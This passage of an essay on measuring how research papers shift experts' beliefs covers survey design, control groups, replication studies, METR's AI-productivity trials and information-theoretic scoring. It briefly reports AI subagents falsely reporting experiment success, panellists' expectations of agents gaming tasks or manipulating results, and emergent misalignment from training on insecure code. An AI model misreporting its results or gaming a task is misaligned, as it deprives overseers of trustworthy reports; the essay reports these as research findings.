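panellists, where *s* is the standard deviation of their individual shifts. If *s* is 15 percentage points, about 18 people are enough to detect a shift of 10 points, and about 71 to detect a shift of 5.

This assumes that the same people answer both times. If she surveyed different people before and after, differences between individuals would add noise to the comparison. If the credences in each survey had a standard deviation of 25 points, she would need about 98 people before and another 98 after to detect a 10-point shift. She should also invite more people than she needs, because some will not return for the second survey.

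Making a panel larger does not correct its bias. If the people who reply are mainly those with strong views on interpretability, 200 replies will give a precise estimate of their beliefs rather than the field's. Thirty people chosen at random, and paid enough that most of them reply, would be more useful. In a specialty with only 40 active researchers, the person running the survey can ask them all.

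### The community's prior and the pioneer's

Sometimes the person who proposes an experiment already expects the result that everyone else doubts. Suppose a researcher gives her hypothesis 80% credence and the panel gives it 15%. She runs the experiment and gets a result that is six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her credence rises 16 points to 96%, and the panel's rises 36 points to 51%.

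The funder should use the community's belief shift to measure what the field learned from the paper, for the reason Mikhaeil and Green gave. But the pioneer's prior is also worth recording, ideally before her first pilot study. If she is right about several claims that her colleagues doubted, the funder has some reason to support her next proposal even if it seems unlikely to work. The community's belief shifts can't provide that reason, because they would be the same if she had chosen her experiments at random.

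The organiser should also record the community's prior as individual answers, not just an average, and calculate how far each person moved before averaging the shifts. Suppose half the panel gives a claim 5% and the other half gives it 95%, so the average is 50%. If a careful experiment then shows that both sides had relied on faulty data, and everyone moves to 50%, the average stays the same although every panellist has moved 45 points.

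Asking people what they expect others to believe, as well as what they believe themselves, can show whether a minority may know something the majority doesn't. Evans and colleagues describe a 2017 study that asked both questions. For example, most people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong, so more people choose Harrisburg than the group predicts. The study found that the correct answer tended to be the one more popular than expected.

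On an alignment panel, 30% might expect the probe to pass, while the average panellist predicts that only 10% will expect this. That gap would be a reason to ask the minority for its evidence. It would be weaker evidence that the minority is right than in the Pennsylvania case, because some people already know the capital, but possibly nobody knows the result of an experiment that has not been run. The minority may instead belong to a small school of thought that knows its view is unpopular.

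### When the request gives the result away

Researchers rarely ask colleagues to predict a dull finding, so a request for predictions is evidence that the finding is interesting. Suppose 20 of 100 projects produce a striking result, and the teams ask colleagues for predictions on 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. A panellist who would otherwise have given a striking result a 20% chance should give it 10 in 14, or 71%, once she is asked. When the paper confirms the result, her credence will rise by 29 points instead of 80, and she will seem to have learned much less from the paper than she did.

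The best remedy is to collect predictions for every project a funder supports, before the experiments begin. Forecasters then can't infer anything about the result from being asked. Vivalt's platform asked for projects that had no results yet, partly so that researchers could use the forecasts to improve their designs. She also suggested that researchers with a null result, which journals often find uninteresting, could use the forecasts to show that experts had expected an effect. For that purpose, researchers should see the forecasts only after finishing their analysis, so that they can't adjust it to make the result look more surprising.

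Some results are so unexpected that nobody thinks to ask about them in advance. Someone who already knows the result then has to write the questions and send them out before publication. The team that discovered emergent misalignment did this with a survey of experts, and the responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. Those responses are useful evidence if someone later claims the result was obvious.

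Measuring a belief shift would require the probabilities experts assign to a result of a stated size, not just a finding that they were surprised. In the open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) where the team found the strongest effect, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers about 6% of the time. An expert might be only mildly surprised by that rate but astonished by 30%.

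When the result is already known, the organiser can hide it in a list of invented results (decoys). For a model trained on insecure code, the list might include reduced mathematical ability, more frequent refusals to write code, insecure code in other programming languages and harmful answers to unrelated questions. Panellists give a credence for each item without knowing which one prompted the survey. If a panellist suspects that exactly one of ten equally plausible items is real, she will give each about 10%. That figure partly reflects the length of the list, so it is better to include several real findings, some of them dull, without saying how many.

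Decoys work only if they are as believable and as interesting as the real result. Researchers who write decoys for their own paper may put nine vague ones next to one very specific finding, so somebody else should edit the list. The organiser can test the list by asking a few people outside the panel to pick out the real result. If there is one real result among ten items, guessing would succeed about 10% of the time, and a much higher rate means that the wording reveals which one is real. After the final survey, the organiser should tell the panel which results were invented, so that nobody later remembers a decoy as a finding.

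### How well experts predict results

The best-known experiment that Vivalt describes is by her collaborators Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to press the A and B keys alternately as fast as they could for ten minutes. The incentives varied between workers. For example, some earned an extra cent for every 100 points, paid two weeks later, while others had to wait four weeks for the same bonus. DellaVigna and Pope then asked people to predict how each incentive would affect performance.

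The predictions were imperfect but correlated with the results. Vivalt said that full professors, graduate students and Mechanical Turk workers were about equally accurate. When a listener found this worrying, Vivalt replied that the workers had their own expertise, since they had done similar studies before. Such a comparison can also depend on how the predictions are scored, because someone may know which incentives work best without knowing how many key presses they will produce.

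Forecasts don't have to be very accurate to be useful, because the alternatives are often poor. Vivalt found that using a database of earlier evaluations to predict the effect of a new social programme typically gave an error of more than 100%. She also expected expertise to matter more for some subjects than others, and gave AI as a possible example.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare AI researchers' expectations with the outcome. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Beforehand, the team surveyed twelve of its collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. The respondents knew how the agents would operate but not which research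 questions the agents would receive. One respondent skipped the question about ways the agents might fail, so some totals are out of eleven.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least a "weak accept" | Median credence 30% | The reviewers rejected both papers |
| Some findings of interest to the original authors | Median credence 60% | Yes, but minor ones |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected this | Yes |
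| A loop of errors that the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected this | No; the team had to fix one software bug |
| Obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 expected this | Yes; both papers were too long |
| Selective reporting or similar manipulation of results | 7 of 11 expected this | The team found none |
| False reports of an experiment's success | 4 of 11 expected this | Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case |

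The panel correctly expected the agents to show weak research judgement but underestimated their engineering. The agents debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They were also more honest than most of the panel expected, and abandoned attractive claims that failed testing.

Two rejections do not show that 30% was the wrong credence for acceptance, since something with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. Testing whether the panel's probabilities are accurate would take many more papers. The totals in the other rows are harder to interpret, because someone who thinks an outcome 55% likely and someone who is certain of it both count as expecting it. The samples are also small. If the eleven respondents were a random sample of a larger group, 7 out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 85%. But they were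 coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues note that many of them had different priors from the core team, and that some members of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without limit.

Some questions were also hard to score. Half the respondents expected the agents to review their own work productively. The agents' reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Whether that was productive depends on whether one judges the review or the revision. Similarly, some collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was close to gaming the task, while the team's definition covered only papers that deceived the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported finding.

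The panel's mistake about engineering is a reason for caution for a funder choosing the most promising project, but it is useful information for one measuring learning. Nine of the eleven respondents had expected the agents to get stuck, so the panel could probably learn more from the agents' success at engineering than from their failure to get a paper accepted.

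## Collecting beliefs after the results, and again later

Kirgis and colleagues do not appear to have questioned their twelve respondents again after the reviews came in, so nobody knows how much the agents' success at engineering changed their minds. Finding out would have required a second survey. The easiest way to run one is to send panellists the paper and repeat the original questions in the same words, but this method tends to count changes in belief that had other causes as effects of the paper.

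### Asking the same people twice

Suppose 40 researchers give their credence that instructed and uninstructed lies leave the same trace inside language models, the hypothesis behind the invented paper on lie detection. Three weeks later they are asked to read the paper and answer again. Thirty reply, and the average credence of those thirty has risen from 38% to 57%.

Some of those 19 points may be politeness. The panellists know that a funder paid for the paper and now wants to hear whether it changed their minds. Researchers also like to seem open to evidence, which can lead them to overstate how much their beliefs changed. Anonymous answers and a surveyor with no stake in the paper both help. The form can also include a few questions that the paper has no bearing on, because any change in those answers must come from something else.

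If the ten people who didn't reply stopped reading because the paper hadn't convinced them, and their beliefs didn't change, the average shift for all 40 was about 14 points. The funder can check whether those ten people's first answers differed from everyone else's, and she can pay participants more for the second survey than for the first.

People also answer the same question differently on different days. If each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 14 points. The rises and falls cancel out in an average of signed changes, but measures of belief shift usually average the absolute changes, so a panel that had learned nothing would seem to have moved by about 11 points.

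Finally, within three weeks another team may publish on the same subject, or a company may release a model that changes how researchers see the question.

### Adding a control group

A control group lets the funder subtract the effect of other news. She randomly divides 60 researchers into two groups of 30, and everyone answers the lie-detection questions. Over the next three weeks, a company announces that it uses probes to catch lies in its own products. One group then reads the lie-detection paper, while the other rereads an unrelated alignment paper from the previous year, which should teach them very little about lying. Then everyone answers the questions again.

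| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lie-detection paper | 38% | 57% | +19 points |
| Reread an unrelated paper | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

Both groups had the same chance to hear the announcement, so the control group's 6-point change estimates the combined effect of the announcement and any other drift. Subtracting it leaves an estimated effect of 13 points for the paper. The control group is given something to read so that its members also spend an hour thinking about alignment and know they are being studied.

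Subtracting the control group's shift makes the estimate less precise. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 13-point estimate runs from about 5 to 21 points. A funder who needed 18 people to detect a 10-point shift without a control group would need about 72 with one, 36 in each group.

Some bias from politeness remains in this design, because only the people who read the lie-detection paper have reason to think that anyone expects them to change their beliefs. The comparison also fails if the control group reads the paper on its own, because the funder then subtracts part of the effect she wanted to measure. It is best to run both surveys before the paper is public, with the authors' permission, and to ask the control group at the end whether they have seen it.

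An experimenter could also skip the first survey. She would randomly choose half the panel to read the paper, survey everyone once, and use the answers from the half who hadn't read it as the prior. With only one survey, nobody can drop out between surveys or try to look consistent with an earlier answer. But comparing different people requires a much larger panel, and she would not learn how far any individual's beliefs moved.

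Another reason to leave out the first survey is that answering it may change how people read. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, showed online participants scatterplots, some of which misrepresented the relationship that had generated them. Participants who first drew the relationship they expected made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than those who gave an opinion only after seeing the data. Reading a scatterplot is a much smaller task than reading a paper, so the effect on an alignment panel could be larger or smaller. If it exists, panellists who state their priors will learn different things from a paper than ordinary readers do. A funder with enough participants could have one group skip the first survey, then compare its answers after reading the paper with those of the group that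 took both surveys.

### Asking in advance what each result would change

The funder can also ask all its questions before the experiment ends, by having panellists say what they would believe after different results. A panellist might say that her credence in the hypothesis would be 30% if the probe caught 40% of the uninstructed lies, and 50% if it caught 60%. If the paper then reports 52%, a straight line between her two answers gives a predicted posterior of 42%.

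Asking panellists in advance what they would believe after each possible result removes the need for a second survey, so dropout and other news can't distort the measured change in beliefs. Panellists also have to decide how much the experiment would prove before they know whether they will like the result. The funder can see which results would change beliefs while there is still time to change the experiment. However, panellists have to predict their own reactions, and they are reacting to an imagined number, whereas a real paper also includes graphs, failed attempts and perhaps details that raise doubts. The method also can't cover a result that nobody thought to list.

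### What psychologists did with replication results

The closest precedent is McDiarmid's (2021) University of Alabama dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, which tested both a second survey and advance predictions. McDiarmid followed psychologists through a series of large replications, in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments. He recruited graduate students and more senior psychologists at conferences and through professional mailing lists. They received a $10 gift card for the first survey and $20 for the second.

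In the first survey, each participant read summaries of three published findings from a pool of 35 that other teams were about to replicate. For each finding, the participant estimated the true size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. McDiarmid measured effects in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups) and counted anything below 0.1 as trivial. Half the participants, chosen at random, also read how the replication would work and predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results.

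Between a year and eighteen months later, participants read summaries of the replication results and answered again. The second survey repeated the original finding but not their earlier answers. Of the 1,820 people who completed the first survey, 482 did not take up the invitation to the second. After other losses and exclusions, including 139 people who said they hadn't understood critical questions, McDiarmid analysed the remaining 1,096.

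He worked out what Bayes' rule required by converting each person's two initial answers into a bell curve over possible effect sizes and combining it with the replication result, weighting each by its precision. In his illustration, someone expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. A replication finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The replication is about eight times as precise as the prior, so the combined estimate is close to 0.07, and the probability of a non-trivial effect (one above 0.1) falls from 85% to 27%.

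The averages below are probabilities that the effect was more than trivial. The predicted figures come only from the half who made predictions.

| By Bayes' rule, confidence should have | Before | After | Predicted in advance | Implied by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 63% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Risen | 68% | 80% | 70% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their minds a great deal and in the right direction, but their confidence fell only about 60% as much as the model implied it should, and rose only about 40% as much. Even those who rated a replication as high in quality and very similar to the original changed their minds too little. Their confidence in the disappointing findings fell to 17%, while the model implied 4%.

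That shortfall partly depends on the model, which treats the replication as a perfect test of the original claim. A reader who suspects that the replication went wrong, or that the effect appears only in some settings, should move less. The bell curve is also an assumption. McDiarmid calculated that the shortfall would disappear only if the priors were about 2.75 times as narrow as he assumed, which he considered implausible. Participants read short summaries, and he thought they might have reacted differently to full papers. Some probably guessed that he was studying belief change and moved further as a result.

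The group he called "control" skipped the predictions but saw the replication results like everyone else, so the design can't separate the effect of the results from other changes over that year or so. If psychologists had grown 5 points more sceptical of all published findings in the meantime, the replications would account for a fall of 30 points rather than 35, and a rise of 17 rather than 12. It is hard to think of a general drift that would explain both changes, though, because the two sets of answers moved in opposite directions.

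Participants predicted fairly well how disappointing results would change their beliefs. When a replication was encouraging, they expected to become only slightly more confident, but their confidence rose about 10 points more than they had predicted. *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), UC Merced's account of the published version of the research, describes psychologists as good at predicting how their beliefs would change. That seems fair for the direction of the change, but a funder who had relied on these predictions would have missed most of what participants learned from the successful replications.

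McDiarmid expected psychologists who were personally invested in a finding to resist changing their minds, but found little sign of this. Those who wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did when the results went against it, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people with the same prior, those who were more invested ended up only slightly more confident. This is mildly reassuring for a panel of alignment researchers, many of whom have favourite approaches, although few of the psychologists were judging work on which their own careers depended.

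### A survey without a control group

In March 2026 the organisers of a public talk at Harvard ran a before-and-after survey on the risk of human extinction from AI. The survey is a good example of what can't be established without a comparison group, though it didn't measure what a paper taught, because the talk presented arguments rather than new experimental results.

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who attended. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly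 permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

Random variation would rarely produce such a lopsided split, and little other news could have reached the audience in an hour. But the organisers can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. The audience had just listened together to a confident speaker who was also one of the two people running the survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure, and suggest that anonymous polling reduced it somewhat. Thinking about extinction for an hour might also raise the figure, regardless of the arguments.

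A second, randomly chosen audience could have heard an unrelated talk, which would have shown how much people's answers change just because they are asked twice. To separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of hearing a confident speaker on this subject, the organisers would have needed another audience to hear an equally good speaker argue that the risk is low.

They also lack matched answers from half the attendees. If none of those people changed their minds, the average shift across all attendees was about 3 points, not 6.

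Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised them and two lowered them. But the survey asked about previous exposure only after the event, though it could easily have asked at the start. Someone who had just heard several arguments for the first time might decide that she had known less than she thought, so the timing of the question could explain part of the pattern.

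### Six and twelve months later

A survey in the week a paper appears records first impressions. In a sense, so did McDiarmid's second survey. Participants answered immediately after reading the replication summaries, so we don't know whether their new beliefs lasted. Asking again after six months gives other researchers time to run the code, look for errors and try the method on their own models. After twelve months there may be a replication, or at least a new generation of models to test.

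Suppose the panel's average credence in the lie-detection hypothesis rises from 38% to 57% after they read the paper, then falls to 45% six months later. The funder needs to know why. Perhaps someone found that the probe was detecting the length of the answers, a better experiment gave a different result, or the panelists forgot the details and drifted back toward their old opinions. Briefly asking each person what changed their mind will help distinguish these explanations, although people are not always right about their own reasons.

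By the time of the later surveys, the control group will have read the paper too, so the funder can no longer use that group to subtract changes in belief that the paper didn't cause. The later surveys measure what the field believes, but only the first comparison isolates the paper's effect.

Surveying people more than twice can reveal which evidence persuaded them. Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, surveyed scientists working on six replication projects, each spread over many laboratories. The scientists gave their credence in the original effect and estimated its size before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone else's. An alignment funder could similarly survey a panel before a paper's results, after them, and after a replication, to see whether the panel believed the paper before the replication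 or only afterward.

### Surprise and replication

A later survey is most useful for surprising results, because they are less likely to hold up. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of 100 studies from psychology journals. Only about 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Findings that raters considered more surprising were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24. This relationship is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in whether a study replicated, and many surprising findings replicated.

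Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect such a pattern even if every researcher is careful and honest. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports one by mistake 5% of the time. If a hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a positive result makes it 94% likely. If it had a 10% chance, the same result makes it only 64% likely, so more than a third of such discoveries are false. The less likely discovery still moves beliefs further (54 points against 44). A funder who surveys a panel only once will therefore give her highest scores to papers with a considerable chance of being wrong.

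Researchers can predict, to some extent, which findings will replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) summarises four projects in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so that a contract's price was roughly the market's probability of replication. Counting any price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 76 of 104 studies, or 73%. A simple survey of beliefs was right for 68 of 103, or 66%. For comparison, McDiarmid cites an overall replication rate of 55% for 51 findings in three other large projects (one of which overlaps with these), so always predicting success there would have been right 55% of the time.

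Replication results are relatively easy to forecast because forecasters can see the original result, its sample size and its *p*-value. Viganola and colleagues also tested forecasts of 22 hypotheses in new experiments, which were part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The experiments used an online game to study what makes groups want to innovate. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under its rival. Neither the market, in which 39 people traded, nor the survey predicted the results well. The test was weak because it covered only 22 hypotheses, but most alignment experiments are also new rather than replications, so a funder shouldn't assume that the 73% figure for replications applies to them.

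The second survey can also include a quick question about replication: "If an independent team repeats this experiment on the same model, will it get an effect at least half as large?" A panellist may consider a paper important but doubt its result, and this question records her doubt separately. Unlike many hypothesis questions, it can be resolved within a few months if somebody repeats the experiment.

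### METR's trial of AI coding tools

A finding can also lose its relevance without anyone showing that it was wrong. The best example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintain. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly an hour or two long, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

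The team collected forecasts from the programmers and outside experts, then asked the programmers again after they finished. The table shows everyone's answers as the time a task would take with AI if it takes an hour without it.

| Source | Change in time | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
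| Programmers, after the tasks | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. After completing about fifteen tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, the programmers still believed that it had made them faster. Every task was different, so they couldn't compare how long the same task took with and without AI. Their average estimate had moved by only 4 points, and a funder who took that second estimate as the posterior would have concluded that the trial taught very little. The second survey therefore has to come after panellists see the analysed result.

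Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. Several of the five are specific to expert programmers working on mature software they know well. Becker and colleagues state that their result does not rule out a speedup from future models in the same setting.

Newer tools arrived quickly, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

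METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much more.

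METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported, partly because programmers in its earlier trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

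METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew the 2025 result better than anyone, so this resembles a comparison between people who have read a paper and people who haven't. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the earlier gap made its staff more realistic, but it points out that they may have overreacted to the old finding or may do work in which AI helps less. People weren't randomly assigned to METR, so the survey can't show which explanation is right. METR hopes to survey the same respondents again, partly to compare the gains they predicted with those they later report.

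Evidence from inside companies also points to faster work, though it measures other things. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026). Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but with agents, code review took longer and became a bottleneck, so output rose less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming code quality was unchanged. Others at METR disagree with him.

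In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment estimates the pace of progress, so it doesn't replace the 2025 measurement of how long a programmer takes to complete a task.

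### Wrong findings and outdated ones

Someone who read the trial in July 2025 might have become fairly sure that AI tools slow down experienced programmers, then abandoned that belief by the end of 2026 because new tools had come out. Their survey answers would look the same if they had abandoned it because the trial had miscounted the hours. For a funder, a miscount would mean they had paid for a wrong result, whereas new tools would mean only that a correct result had become outdated.

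The available evidence favours the second explanation. METR's original programmers went from an estimated 19% slower to 18% faster, a difference of 37 points with a standard error of about 15 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The known selection of tasks should have made the speedup look smaller than it was. But only ten of the sixteen programmers returned, and the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks all changed at once. Repeating the trial with the tools of early 2025 would test the original finding directly, but few people now have a reason to do that.

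The question writer can avoid most of this confusion by putting dates in the questions. A panel might have answered two versions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Before the paper | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI tools from early 2025 slow down experienced programmers working on their own projects? | 15% | 75% | 72% |
| Do the best tools available on the day of this survey slow them down? | 15% | 60% | 8% |

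The first row shows that the panel still trusts the trial, and the second shows that it no longer expects the same result today. If the form had asked only whether "AI tools slow down experienced programmers", some panellists would have answered about the trial and others about programmers today, so their average would have meant very little.

An alignment panel needs the same pair of questions for almost every experiment on a current model. For the lie-detection paper, the first would be whether the probe really detected uninstructed lies in the model the team tested, and the second whether it would detect them in the best model available on the day of the survey. If the panel's credence in a yes to the second question falls after a year while its credence in a yes to the first holds steady, the funder has no reason to think less of the team, but she may want to pay to repeat the experiment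 on a newer model.

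## Scoring the change in belief

After both surveys, the organiser has two answers from each panellist and wants to turn them into a score she can compare across papers. The obvious score is the change in percentage points. Suppose Ruth goes from 20% to 60% on a claim and Omar goes from 50% to 90%. Both moved 40 points, but Ruth went from doubting the claim to being unsure about it, while Omar went from being unsure to being fairly confident. Whether they learned the same amount depends on the score, and statisticians and economists disagree about which score is right.

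### Scores for a yes-or-no claim

Surprise depends only on the probability *p* that a panellist gave to the result that occurred:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p$$

A result scores 1 bit if the researcher gave it a 50% chance, 2 bits if she gave it 25%, and one more bit for each further halving. Knuteson used a logarithm so that the scores of unrelated discoveries can be added. He argued that stapling two papers together should not change their total merit, so a paper with two unrelated discoveries should score the same as the combined total of two papers with one each.

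But surprise depends only on how likely the panellist thought the result was, not on how much the result changes their belief in the claim. In the earlier example of a model that might break its rules more often when nothing in the prompt hints at a test, finding a gap scores 1.8 bits in the first version and 5.2 bits in the second, although it raises the panellist's credence in the claim equally in both.

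Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the claim itself. For a credence *p*,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 bit for someone at 50%. Lindley measured information by the fall in entropy, *H(p)* − *H(q)*, where *p* is the prior and *q* the posterior. Omar's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so he scores 0.53 bits. Ruth's entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97, so she scores −0.25 bits, as if reading the paper had made her forget something.

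An experiment that was worth running can still get a negative score. If a panellist follows Bayes' rule, her entropy falls on average across the results she might see. In the rule-breaking example, finding a gap raises her entropy by 0.263 bits and finding none lowers it by 0.219 bits. These results have chances of 28% and 72%, so her entropy falls by 0.084 bits on average. Entropy reduction is therefore a reasonable way to choose between experiments in advance. But once the paper is out, the funder has only one result to score, and that result may have made everybody less certain.

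The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D(q‖p)*, which McCaslin and colleagues used to choose questions, is never negative and is zero only when the belief hasn't changed. For Ruth it is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.8) = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 bits. For Omar it is 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits, almost the same. Averaged over the possible results of an experiment, the divergence equals the expected fall in entropy (0.084 bits in the rule-breaking example), even though the two scores differ for single results.

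Mikhaeil and Green point out that the surprise of a result sets an upper limit on the divergence, which gives the organiser a simple check on the answers. If a panellist thought a result was 50% likely, and their beliefs move by more than 1 bit when it arrives, they can't have followed Bayes' rule.

The divergence is much more sensitive than percentage points to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% scores 0.020 bits, more than eighty times as much as a rise from 50% to 50.9%. This sensitivity seems right for claims about rare catastrophes, where a tenfold increase in probability may justify a great deal of spending. If a form rounds answers to the nearest whole per cent, it will lose most of the information on such questions.

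### Accuracy gain

None of these scores depends on whether the claim is true. If the claim eventually resolves, the organiser can check whether the panel moved in the right direction. Under the log score, a proper scoring rule, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be the case. Her accuracy gain is the posterior's score minus the prior's:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the claim is true,}\qquad \log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it is false}$$

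Ruth gains 1.58 bits if the claim is true and loses 1 bit if it is false.

| Score | Ruth, 20% to 60% | Omar, 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | 40 | 40 |
| Entropy reduction | −0.25 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.55 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Accuracy gain if the claim is true | 1.58 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Accuracy gain if the claim is false | −1.00 bits | −2.32 bits |

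Ruth can calculate her expected gain before the claim resolves. Her posterior gives the claim a 60% chance, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 bits, the same as her divergence. The two are always equal, because weighting the two possible gains by *q* and 1 − *q* produces the formula for *D(q‖p)*. The divergence is therefore the accuracy gain that a panellist should expect to have made, judging by her own posterior.

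Ruth's posterior may be wrong. If only 30% of the claims she rates at 60% come true, each move like this one lowers her accuracy by 0.22 bits on average. Her accuracy improves only if at least 39% of them come true. A funder with a few dozen resolved questions can compare the panel's average divergence with its average accuracy gain. If the gain is much smaller than the divergence, the panel learned less than it thought.

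The same reasoning works for other ways of grading forecasts, such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of her error. The expected gain is then the square of the change in credence, which is 0.4² = 0.16 for both Ruth and Omar.

### Scores for a quantity

When a question is about an amount, such as the share of lies that a probe will catch, Mikhaeil and Green recommend measuring the change with the Wasserstein-2 distance. Imagine the prior as earth heaped along a ruler, and find the cheapest way to move it into the shape of the posterior, where moving earth twice as far costs four times as much. The distance is the square root of the average cost. For two bell curves with means *μ₀* and *μ₁* and standard deviations *σ₀* and *σ₁*, it is

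$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2}$$

For the same curves, the entropy reduction is log₂(*σ₀*/*σ₁*) and the divergence is

$$D = \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Mikhaeil and Green's main example is a set of four field experiments on whether lawn signs win votes. In each, researchers randomly chose which electoral districts or precincts would get a few dozen roadside signs for a candidate, then compared the candidate's vote share in places with and without signs. Campaign professionals had been lukewarm about signs, so Mikhaeil and Green assume a prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The last two columns of the table apply the other formulas to the same experiments.

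| Experiment | Estimate (standard error) | Belief afterwards (standard deviation) | Wasserstein-2 | Divergence | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 (1.7) | 2.2 (1.6) | 4.0 points | 1.13 bits | 1.64 bits |
| Second | −1.4 (5.7) | 1.9 (1.6) | 0.3 points | 0.02 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Third | 1.8 (0.9) | 1.9 (0.8) | 0.8 points | 0.46 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Fourth | −1.2 (2.6) | 1.6 (0.7) | 0.3 points | 0.08 bits | 0.06 bits |
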